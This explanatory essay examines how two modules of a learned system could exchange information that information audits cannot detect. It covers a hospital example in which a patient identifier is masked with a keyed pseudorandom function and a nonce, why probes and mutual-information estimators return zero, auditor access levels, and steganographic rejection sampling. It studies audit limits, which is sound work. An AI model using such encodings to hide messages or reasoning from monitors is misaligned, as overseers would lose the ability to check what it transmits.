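# Pseudorandom and Steganographic Encodings That Evade Information Audits

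## What is an information audit, and what would it mean to evade one?

An information audit measures how much a message between two parts of a learned system reveals about something the message is not supposed to carry. These parts are often modules, each a neural network or a piece of one, that pass each other short lists of numbers (vectors). An auditor collects the vectors and computes how strongly they depend on the quantity they should not carry. If the result is near zero, people usually conclude that the quantity was not transmitted.

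Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Two parties who share a short secret number can exchange messages full of information about some third thing, and anyone without the number finds only noise. If two modules exchanged vectors of that sort, the audit would find nothing while the receiving module recovered everything. An encoding that does both evades the audit. "Evade" implies no motive here, since training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce an error and nobody has to intend the result.

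### A patient record and eight numbers

Suppose a hospital uses two modules to predict whether a patient will need to come back within thirty days. The first module, the sender, reads the whole patient record and passes eight numbers to the second, the receiver. Each number represents a named concept, such as age band, blood pressure or kidney function. The receiver predicts from these numbers alone. The eight numbers form the interface between the modules, and the vector of their values for a given patient is the message, Z.

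The record also contains a 128-bit identifier, which the hospital's software generated at random when it created the record. This identifier is the secret, X. It is unrelated to a new patient's health, so the message should carry no information about it. But a returning patient has the same identifier as before, so a receiver that recovers it could look up the outcome it memorised for that patient in training. The lookup would appear to be a prediction based on blood pressure and kidney function.

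The vector has plenty of room for the identifier. If each number takes 32 bits of memory, the vector has 256 bits. If each concept has a sixteen-step scale, the concepts need four bits each, or 32 in all, which leaves 224.

A narrow interface gives a module only the information it is supposed to receive. This makes the module easier to understand, because a person can list everything its output could depend on. It also leaves the module less information to use in any computation its designers do not know about. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the idea its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of a network so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for getting the concepts wrong. One of their systems predicted ten clinical variables from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then used them to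 grade arthritis. A radiologist who saw that a supposed bone spur was an artefact could correct that value and see the grade change. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it did reduce it somewhat on a second task, identifying birds.

The approach has since reached much larger models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter language model a concept module with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Other designers pass vectors instead of text between whole language models. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyzed this arrangement to see what the vectors contribute.

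A number labeled "kidney function" can also encode other information, however. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual training penalty requires each component to predict its concept but does not keep out other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the penalty. Correcting a value by hand is then risky, because the edit may also change the other information it encodes. Researchers call this extra information leakage and have devised scores to measure it, although Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign when the list of concepts is incomplete. That argument does not apply to a random identifier, because it is not a medical concept that the list could be missing.

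### Measuring what a message carries

The yardstick comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Entropy, written H(X), measures uncertainty in bits. Take a secret made of two fair coin flips. It has four equally likely values, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and its entropy is 2 bits. Now a message arrives that gives the first flip. Two candidates remain, so the uncertainty left over, H(X|Z), is 1 bit. Mutual information is the average drop:

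I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

A message that copied both flips would score 2, and an unrelated coin flip would score 0.

Suppose a fourth message reveals only whether the two flips match. That also rules out two of the four candidates, so the mutual information is again 1 bit. But someone who uses the message to guess either flip alone does no better than chance. The information is about the pair, so a test that checks one flip at a time will miss it. The hospital's identifier has 128 bits of entropy, so there are vastly more combinations that a test could miss.

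In practice nobody hands the auditor the probabilities. The auditor has samples, pairs of identifier and vector, and two common ways to use them.

A probe is a small model trained to predict the secret from the message. For the identifier, an auditor might train 128 probes, one per bit, and test them on 10,000 records kept out of training. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, with a standard error of half a percentage point. If all 128 probes score about 50%, the audit finds no dependence, but this shows only that probes of this design, with this much training data, failed. If a probe succeeds, it shows that the information is decodable but not whether the model uses it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Yang and colleagues make the same point about receivers, which may be unable to access information that an independently trained probe decodes easily.

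An estimator uses the samples to estimate the mutual information itself, which covers every kind of dependence, including the matching coins, but is hard to estimate. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reviews the difficulties. Older estimators, which assume little about the data, do not scale to long vectors. Newer ones train a neural network. One popular type can never return more than the logarithm of the number of samples it compares at once, so with batches of 1,024 it returns at most 10 bits, even if the true value is 128. Another type has no such ceiling, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. A result of zero from a trained estimator, like a failed probe, does not rule out dependence, because a different network might have found some.

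### Absent, readable, or unreadable without a key

People usually take a clean audit as proof that the information is absent. In the hospital, that would mean the eight numbers are the same whatever identifier the record has. In the opposite case, the information is present and readable. For example, the sender might copy some bits of the identifier into the last digits of the blood-pressure value, where a probe with enough data detects them. Audits distinguish these two cases well.

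Information audits can fail when the information is present but unreadable without a key. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's definition, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because the definition allows unlimited computation, which would break the code. An analyst with an ordinary computer learns nothing from them. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same reasoning to training data. Encrypting the text doesn't change its mutual information with the labels, but a model that could predict the labels from the original text no longer can.

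Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a second quantity, usable information (also called V-information), defined as the reduction in prediction loss that a restricted class of predictors can get from a message. Its value depends on which predictors are in the class. Processing a message, for example by decrypting it, can increase usable information but never mutual information. A probe measures only the information that probes like it can use, but auditors report the result as though it were mutual information. They therefore miss hidden encodings, which contain mutual information that the probe can't use.

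The gap depends on a key, a value that the sender and receiver use to encode and decode and that the auditor lacks. *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) describes the simplest scheme, the one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key of the same length. If the parties use each pad only once, the encrypted message alone reveals nothing about the original, even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. Two trained modules, however, keep the same weights from one patient to the next, so any key stored in those weights is short and reused. With the key fixed, each vector can completely determine its identifier, in which case the mutual information between them is the full 128 bits.

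The difficulty of finding the key protects such a message. A 128-bit key (the match with the identifier's length is a coincidence) has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need some 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Cryptographers call a test efficient if the resources it needs grow at most polynomially with the length of the key, or, in a concrete case, if it stays within a stated resource limit. They call a string pseudorandom if a short key produced it and no efficient test can tell it from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. The probes and estimators that an auditor can practically run are efficient tests, so they should all find nothing if the part of the vector that holds the identifier is pseudorandom.

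### Two prisoners and a warden

An encoding that looks random can still look suspicious. If each of the eight numbers normally takes one of sixteen set values, an auditor can notice a vector with long, erratic trailing digits without being able to read it. Steganography addresses this problem. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* distinguishes it from cryptography, which conceals the content of a message, whereas steganography conceals the fact that there is a secret at all. The computer scientist Christian Cachin told the magazine that a sender "has lost the game" if the hidden message is detected.

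The standard picture dates from 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and they can communicate only through letters carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows the letters on condition that he can read everything in them, partly because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners accept and try to set up a hidden channel within the letters, avoiding anything that looks like a code because the warden would then end the correspondence.

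In the hospital, the sender and receiver correspond to the prisoners, and the auditor corresponds to the warden. The prisoners could have agreed on a code before their arrest, and modules could similarly develop one if engineers train them together, since each then adapts to the other. The warden compares the letters with his idea of an ordinary letter. The formal counterpart of that idea is the carrier distribution, which innocent messages are expected to follow. An information audit is narrower and only tests whether the message depends on one particular secret. An encoding can therefore pass the audit and still look unusual to a warden who knows what ordinary vectors are like.

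### What the auditor may touch

Simmons's warden reads letters, but an auditor of a learned system can often do more. Whether a channel could be hidden from the auditor depends on what kind of access the auditor has.

| The auditor has | What this allows in the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Recorded pairs | Comparing past identifiers with past vectors, by probe or estimator |
| Chosen inputs | Submitting one record twice with different identifiers and comparing the two vectors |
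| Control of random seeds (the values that fix a program's random draws) | Repeating that comparison with the sender's randomness held still, so that chance cannot explain a difference |
| Weights | Reading the sender's parameters and tracing what it does with the identifier |
| The receiver itself | Feeding it altered vectors to see whether predictions move, or using it as a decoder |

An auditor who cannot detect an encrypted identifier in recorded pairs may detect it immediately with the second and third kinds of access combined. If the auditor changes only the identifier and the vector also changes, the identifier influences the vector, even if no one can tell how. This test does not show how many bits get through or whether the receiver uses them.

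Auditors rarely get to choose how much access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by depth. A black-box auditor may only query a system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights, and the right to fine-tune. Code, training data and documentation fall under a separate category, outside-the-box access. The hospital's eight numbers are internal activations, so a black-box auditor would see the records and the predictions but not the vector. Even recorded pairs therefore require grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classes the right to change the sampling algorithm as grey-box, and this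 is the item on its list closest to control of seeds. Yet according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced systems often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

Giving auditors more access does not always improve detection. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams examined a model that colleagues had secretly trained to pursue a particular goal. Three teams identified the goal, and the only team without the training data failed. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which an AI agent investigated 56 models with implanted behaviours. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which were black-box tools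 that generated many varied prompts. Tools that looked inside the model helped mainly on the easier targets. Both trials concerned hidden behaviour, which must eventually appear in some output, so the results apply only loosely to hidden identifiers, which may never appear in one.

Access to the receiver may matter most, because only the sender and receiver can decode the message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this access to define steganography. The auditor gives the same message to the receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code, then compares how much the message improves each one's performance on a task. If the receiver improves more, the message contained something that only the receiver could use. The auditor doesn't have to decode the message, but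 does have to choose a task that the hidden content helps with. For the hospital, that task might be making predictions about returning patients, since a recovered identifier would help with them but not with new patients.

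## How can two variables share many bits yet pass every efficient test of independence?

An auditor working from a sample of recorded identifier and vector pairs cannot prove that a message carries a large amount of information if the sample is of ordinary size. This is true even when nothing is encrypted, and more computing power does not help. Encryption can prevent the auditor from even noticing that the identifier and vector are dependent at all.

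### What a sample can certify

Suppose the auditor wants a guarantee. From N recorded pairs, the auditor computes a number B and wants to be 99% sure that the true mutual information is at least B, whatever distribution the data came from. Statisticians call this a distribution-free lower bound. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that B can never be large. For any data and any N of 50 or more, B is at most

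2 ln N + 5

with a probability of at least 96%. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A million pairs can therefore certify at most about 47 bits. To certify all 128 bits of the identifier, the hospital would need records of some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ patients.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the secret, so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. The proof therefore only needs to show that a sample cannot certify a large entropy. It considers a secret with an enormous number of possible values, ranked from most to least probable, and constructs a substitute distribution. The substitute keeps the probabilities of the kN² most probable values, for some constant k, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² values. It has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

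A sample of N draws almost never contains the same rare value twice. N draws form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of at most 1/(kN²) of matching on a rare value, so the chance of any match is at most about 1/(2k). Without a match, samples from the original and the impostor show the same pattern of repeats, so nobody can tell which distribution produced them. A bound that holds for every distribution must stay below ln(2kN²) on the impostor, so it must almost always stay below that value on the original too. This value equals 2 ln N + ln(2k). Setting k to 34 gives the 96% in the theorem and makes ln(2k) about 4.2.

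The theorem applies only to auditors who assume nothing about the data, and McAllester and Stratos say that it may not apply to bounds for particular distributions. The hospital's auditor knows that the software draws identifiers uniformly at random. If a decoder recovered 99% of the identifiers of 10,000 new patients, the auditor could certify more than 125 shared bits using Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty by the decoder's error rate. The theorem also does not prevent an auditor from detecting a dependence. If the sender copied ten bits of the identifier into trailing digits, ten of the 128 probes would score close to 100%, and a few thousand records would be enough to establish the dependence.

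Estimators that train a neural network have a related weakness. Many of them use a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. Call a pair genuine if it joins an identifier to its own vector, and shuffled if it joins an identifier to some other patient's vector. For any bounded function T that gives each pair a score,

I(X;Z) ≥ E_genuine[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T],

where E stands for an average. The function T is known as the critic, and the estimator trains it to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The trouble lies in the second average, which can depend almost entirely on rare pairs with very high scores. An event with a probability of one in N is absent from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. McAllester and Stratos show that an estimator which allowed for this risk could not certify more than ln N nats. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE,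 a well-known estimator of this type, becomes accurate with a manageable number of samples.

An auditor can instead estimate the shared information by training one model to predict the secret without the message and another to predict it with the message, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, but it can be large when the true value is large. For an encrypted identifier, it would still be near zero because the second model could not predict the secret any better than the first.

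### Masking the identifier

The hospital's vector had 224 bits to spare. Suppose the sender fills them with

Z = (r, F_k(r) XOR X).

Here r is a nonce, a 96-bit value that the sender draws afresh for each message. The function F_k uses a key k, which both modules have in their weights, to turn the nonce into a 128-bit string called the mask. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the mask is 1011 and the secret is 0110, the result is 1101. Applying the mask again gives back 0110. The receiver therefore reads r, computes F_k(r) and recovers the identifier exactly. No uncertainty remains, so H(X|Z) is zero and I(X;Z) is the full 128 bits.

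For the encoding to evade an audit, F_k must be a pseudorandom function. This means that no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish F_k from a table filled in by coin flips, even if it can choose inputs and see the outputs. The usual practical example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used shared-key cipher. AES turns a 128-bit block into another 128-bit block, so the sender could pad the nonce with zeros and encrypt it to get the mask. The outputs look like coin flips as long as the number of messages stays far below 2⁶⁴.

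Replacing F_k with the table of coin flips shows why the pairs look independent. No efficient test can give noticeably different results after the replacement, because it would then distinguish the function from the table, which the definition rules out. With the table, every new nonce comes with a new random mask, so each message is encrypted with a one-time pad and reveals nothing about the identifier. This argument fails only if a nonce repeats, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ among a million messages. So no efficient test can tell genuine pairs from shuffled ones with more than a negligible advantage, although the genuine pairs share 128 bits and the shuffled pairs share none.

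This leaves open whether 224 random-looking bits would pass for the trailing digits of a real vector, which depends on the carrier distribution.

### Why estimators and probes return zero

We can calculate how little an estimator would detect. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it labels genuine pairs "genuine" and how often it labels shuffled pairs "genuine". Let ε be the largest advantage of any efficient test, and let T be an efficient critic with scores between −M and M.

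By Jensen's inequality, ln E[e^T] is at least E[T]. The Donsker–Varadhan value is therefore at most

E_genuine[T] − E_shuffled[T].

We can turn the critic into a test that outputs "genuine" with probability (T + M)/2M. Its advantage is the difference between the two averages, divided by 2M. No efficient test has an advantage above ε, so the difference and the estimate are both at most 2Mε.

If M = 50 and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the estimate is at most 100 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰ nats, while the true value is 88.7 nats. Someone guessing keys at random would need about 2⁸⁸ guesses to reach an advantage of ε, which would take ten million years at a trillion guesses a second. A critic that had the key could give 50 to every pair in which the decoded identifier matched and −50 to every other pair, and the formula would return the full 88.7 nats, so the limit on the scores does not cause the underestimate.

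The argument carries over to contrastive estimators, which test whether a critic can match each vector to its own identifier within a batch of K pairs. The score for pair i is

T(x_i, z_i) − ln[(1/K) Σ_j e^T(x_j, z_i)].

On shuffled data, this estimate averages zero or less, again by Jensen's inequality, and it always lies between −2M and ln K. Its average on genuine data is therefore at most (2M + ln K)ε, where ε now refers to tests that receive K pairs at once. With batches of 1,024 and the same ε, the bound is again about 10⁻¹⁰ nats. This estimator can return up to 10 bits, so its upper limit does not explain the near-zero result either.

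On shuffled data, a probe for one bit of the identifier is right exactly half the time. Checking whether the probe is right is an efficient test, so the probe's accuracy on genuine data is at most 50% plus ε. An auditor would need on the order of 10²⁴ test records to distinguish an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ from chance.

The critic so far was fixed in advance, but auditors train theirs on data. Training does not help, because the whole audit, including the training, counts as one test. An audit might take N pairs, train critics of several designs, evaluate the best one on held-out pairs and output "dependent" if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the whole procedure runs efficiently, it must output "dependent" almost equally often on genuine and on shuffled data. The estimate may be well above zero because networks overfit, but it would be just as high after shuffling. A larger network or a better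 architecture helps only if training it breaks F_k.

### Why the nonce matters

Suppose the sender leaves out the nonce and combines every identifier with the same mask. Each message bit then either always equals the corresponding identifier bit or always equals its opposite. A probe learns this relationship from a handful of records.

A proper cipher without a nonce does better, but it still encrypts equal secrets to equal messages. Suppose the secret is which of a hospital's ten wards admitted the patient. Ten thousand records would contain only ten different strings in the spare digits. The auditor could count how often each ward occurs with each string in a contingency table, and would find exactly one nonzero cell in every row. The auditor can compute the mutual information from this table without the key. If the wards admit equal numbers of patients, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

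Identifiers have far too many values for such a table, but returning patients would cause the same problem. Two visits by one person would produce identical strings in the spare digits even if the person's blood pressure and kidney function had changed. With a fresh nonce for each visit, the strings differ and no efficient test can link them.

The sender therefore needs a nonce, a value that varies from one message to the next. If the network has no random component, it could compute the nonce from the rest of the record, for example from the last digits of the laboratory results. An auditor who can choose inputs could exploit this by submitting the same record with two different identifiers. Both messages would then have the same nonce and hence the same mask, so combining them by XOR would cancel the masks and leave only the XOR of the two identifiers.

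### What "true" mutual information means here

The figure of 128 bits depends on treating the key as fixed. Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, and that distribution depends on which variables one averages over.

A one-time pad makes every message equally likely for every identifier when averaged over its random masks, so the mutual information between message and identifier is zero. When the mask is fixed at its actual value, the message determines the identifier completely. Both results are correct, but the zero applies to someone who does not know the mask and can learn nothing about it from other messages.

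Two trained modules reuse their key, so averaging no longer removes the information. Suppose the modules exchange N messages, each with an independent secret of n random bits, and treat the 128-bit key as unknown. Anyone who learned the key could decode everything, so the uncertainty about all the secrets together cannot exceed the uncertainty about the key. The messages therefore carry at least

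nN − 128

bits about the secrets. For 10,000 identifiers that is at least 1,279,872 bits out of 1,280,000. Averaging over the key costs almost nothing once the modules have used it a few times. In any case the auditor examines one trained system with one set of weights, so the fixed-key figure is the relevant one.

Ziv Goldfeld and co-authors pointed out in 2019 that, in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is typically infinite. This is because a real number has unlimited digits, and in exact arithmetic all of them count toward the total. An auditor can't use this infinite value to judge what the network learned, since an untrained network would have it too.

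If the secret is discrete, the mutual information is finite but not much more useful. Suppose a sender's only input is the identifier, which shifts one activation by less than a trillionth. If every identifier produces a different shift, the mutual information is 128 bits, the same as with a deliberate code, but no receiver working at ordinary precision could use that information. In practice, rounding and the other contents of the record blur such tiny shifts.

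Sorting the activations into bins gives a finite estimate of the mutual information, but the estimate depends on the bin width. McAllester and Stratos use the fact that the mutual information of continuous variables is the highest value any binning can reach, so refining the bins never lowers the estimate. Goldfeld and his co-authors instead add a little noise to each unit, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it vary with the weights. For the hospital, the simplest remedy is to treat the vector as the 256 bits the receiver gets.

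### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Xu and colleagues define usable information as follows. Let V be a class of predictors, each of which takes a message and returns probabilities for the secret. The remaining uncertainty H_V(X|Z) is the lowest average value of −log f(x|z) that any predictor f in V can reach. H_V(X) is the corresponding figure without the message. Usable information is the difference:

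I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Z).

If V contains every possible function, this difference equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that predictors be able to ignore the message, so the difference is never negative.

Decryption can increase usable information, but it cannot increase mutual information because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. In the hospital, the mutual information is 128 bits before and after decryption, while the usable information for a class of linear probes rises from about zero to 128 bits.

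Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. Suppose the sender put an unkeyed hash of the identifier, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, in the vector's spare digits. A probe would fail to predict the identifier from the vector, but an auditor could predict the spare digits perfectly by hashing the identifier. The receiver could look up returning patients by the hash without reversing it. Even without a key, then, a failed probe in one direction is weaker evidence than it seems.

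Usable information is much easier to estimate in one respect. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a class of limited complexity, the gap between its value on a sample of N points and its true value typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data makes the gap ten times smaller. The logarithmic ceiling that McAllester and Stratos found does not apply here.

But the guarantee assumes that the auditor finds the best predictor in the class, which a keyed encoding makes infeasible. Suppose V contains all neural networks up to the size of the receiver. The receiver's own decoder is then in V, so the usable information is 128 bits. Two recorded pairs would almost certainly be enough to determine the key if the auditor could try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but no efficient training procedure finds the right predictor. Xu and colleagues remark that gradient descent, the usual training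 method, can optimise over the class efficiently in practice. That is reasonable for ordinary data but false here. A trained probe measures only the information found in training, which can be far less than the networks in its class could use.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the content of data into epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy, the remainder that looks random to that observer. The method for separating them is to find the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a computing budget. Epiplexity is the information in that model. A rough estimate of it is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. This area is large when the network keeps learning patterns that improve its predictions.

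A network trained to predict the spare digits in the hospital's vectors would start at a loss of 224 bits per message and stay there. The loss curve would be flat, so the area would be zero and all 224 bits would count as time-bounded entropy. The paper's examples of time-bounded entropy include randomly generated access keys in configuration files and images with shuffled pixels. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a flat curve whether the digits are noise or an encrypted identifier.

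Finzi and colleagues contrast this kind of randomness with the stricter definition that Per Martin-Löf gave in 1966, under which a random sequence must pass every test a computer could run, given any amount of time. Such a sequence has no description much shorter than itself. A million masks from F_k fail that standard, because a short program and a 128-bit key reproduce all of them from their nonces. They look random only to observers who cannot search for the key, which in practice includes every auditor.

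### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

Everything above assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is a conjecture. Cryptographers can build them from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Pseudorandom functions would then not exist, because an auditor who can quickly check a guessed key against a few recorded pairs could also find the key quickly.

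In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both posted disproofs in October, and a simpler one followed a month later (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). OpenAI's algorithm also counts all the solutions in less than exponential time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

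The result matters here because finding a key is a problem of this form: "this key produces these masks from these nonces" can be written as a long list of such conditions. The refutation doesn't rule out pseudorandomness, which requires only that breaking F_k take more than polynomial time. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. The translation also adds thousands of variables for a cipher like AES, so a time that is subexponential in that number can still exceed the 2¹²⁸ steps of trying every key. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* describes both companies' algorithms as purely theoretical. It also reports that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI early on whether encryption was affected, and that the company had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing breaks.

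A second set of results concerns lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some pseudorandom functions rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, as do the new US encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial and far faster than researchers had thought possible.

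The most detailed evaluation is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. It expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make systems in actual use easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

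NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in them. It also said that earlier projections urgently need to be re-evaluated because AI is improving so quickly as an analytic tool.

The most alarming news of that week is the least relevant to hidden channels between modules. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they said that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other US government bodies denied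 an "immediate and widespread threat". The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the official wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, the damage is to public-key methods, which let strangers agree on a key or verify a signature. A sender and receiver that already share a key in their weights do not need these methods.

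Attacks on ciphers with a shared key are more relevant. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version of AES-128 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study shortened versions to judge its margin of safety. The faster attack still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, which is far beyond anything practical, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

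Other shortened ciphers did worse. The model found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that recovers the key from fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted inputs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The gains were less than tenfold against Salsa20, which generates masks from a key and a nonce much as F_k does.

An auditor's ability to detect the identifier in recorded pairs therefore depends heavily on the strength of the masking function. If it is as strong as full AES, nothing published by December 2026 would help. A weaker function could defeat ordinary probes but be broken by a determined cryptanalyst, human or AI. The attacks on AES and LEA began from a published design, but an auditor with only recorded pairs would start from a harder position because they would not know what function the modules were using.

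## How can a hidden message leave its carrier's distribution unchanged?

The auditor has one clue even if the mask is unbreakable, because the 224 random-looking bits stand out in a vector whose scores normally take a few set values. A random string of letters stands out in the same way where a reader expects a sentence.

Steganography removes the clue by starting from ordinary messages. Most senders make some choices that the message's purpose does not determine. A writer picks between "big" and "large", and when a network adds random noise to its output, the noise determines the last digit. A sender with something to hide uses encrypted bits to make those choices. To anyone without the key, the bits look like coin flips, so the choices look as arbitrary as they would in a message that hides nothing.

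### Two definitions of an undetectable message

Suppose noise affects the last digit of the blood-pressure score. When the sender is honest, the digit is 5 in half of all vectors, 4 in a quarter and 6 in a quarter, and nobody can predict which. These probabilities are the carrier distribution, P. A sender that hides a message produces digits with distribution Q, and a definition of security has to state how far Q may differ from P.

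Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures the difference by relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. If the relative entropy is small but not zero, it still limits what any warden can detect, however much computing power the warden has.

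For example, a careless sender might make the three digits equally common. The relative entropy is then ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂(3/4), or about 0.085 bits. Pinsker's inequality limits any test's advantage to √(0.35 D), which is 17% here. The best test for a single vector calls every 5 innocent and has an advantage of ½ − ⅓, or 16.7%. But relative entropy adds up over independent messages. After 100 vectors it is 8.5 bits, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits what a test can detect. An auditor who counted the 5s would find about 33 instead of about 50.

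Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define security by a game instead. The warden can look at any number of innocent messages, then submits chosen secrets to a box that either hides them using the real key or ignores them and returns innocent messages. The warden must tell which kind of box it is. The system is secure if no efficient warden can do this more than negligibly better than chance.

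This definition gives up protection against an observer with unlimited computing power. In exchange, the sender can use one short key for many messages, as with the masks in the previous section. The sender also only needs to draw innocent messages from P, not to know P itself. Hopper and colleagues prove that such systems exist if one-way functions do. The journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* shows that one-way functions and the ability to draw from the carrier are also necessary.

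The most important difference between Cachin's model and an information audit is that Cachin's warden sees only the messages, while an auditor may also know the secret. Suppose the sender copies two bits of the identifier into the last digit by a fixed rule: 00 and 01 become 5, 10 becomes 4, and 11 becomes 6. The identifier's bits are random, so the digits keep exactly the right proportions and the relative entropy is zero. The rule uses no key. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) points out that hiding a message's existence doesn't require one if the hidden content already looks like random noise. But an auditor with recorded pairs of identifiers and digits would find the rule immediately, because the first of the two bits is 0 exactly when the digit is 5.

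This sender would satisfy the warden but fail the information audit, and the sender in the previous section would do the reverse. Both are insecure under Hopper and colleagues' definition, because the warden chooses the secret and then sees the message. A system that meets this definition therefore passes every efficient test, whether on recorded pairs or on the messages alone.

The sender and receiver do not need to share a secret key beforehand. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper gave the first provably secure protocols for this case, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

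### Choosing among innocent messages

The textbook scheme, rejection sampling, hides one bit in each message. The sender and receiver share a pseudorandom function F_k that turns a counter and a message into a single bit, and both advance the counter after every message. To send a 1, the sender draws an innocent message, computes its bit, and sends the message if the bit is 1. Otherwise, the sender draws a second message and sends it, whatever its bit. The receiver applies F_k to the counter and the message that arrives.

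An efficient warden could not tell F_k from a table of coin flips. With such a table, whether the first draw has the right bit, and so whether the sender keeps it, would be a coin flip unrelated to the draw's content. Any replacement would also be an ordinary draw, so the messages would have exactly the carrier distribution. With F_k, they therefore look innocent to an efficient warden.

The price is a high error rate. The first draw has the wrong bit half the time, and so does the second, so a quarter of the bits arrive wrong. Repeats make this worse, because drawing the same message twice gives the same wrong bit twice. If q is the probability that two draws are identical, the error rate is

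1/4 + q/4.

For the blood-pressure digit, q is ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, and the error rate is 11/32, or about 34%. Hopper and colleagues require every message to have a probability below one half, which keeps the error rate below 3/8.

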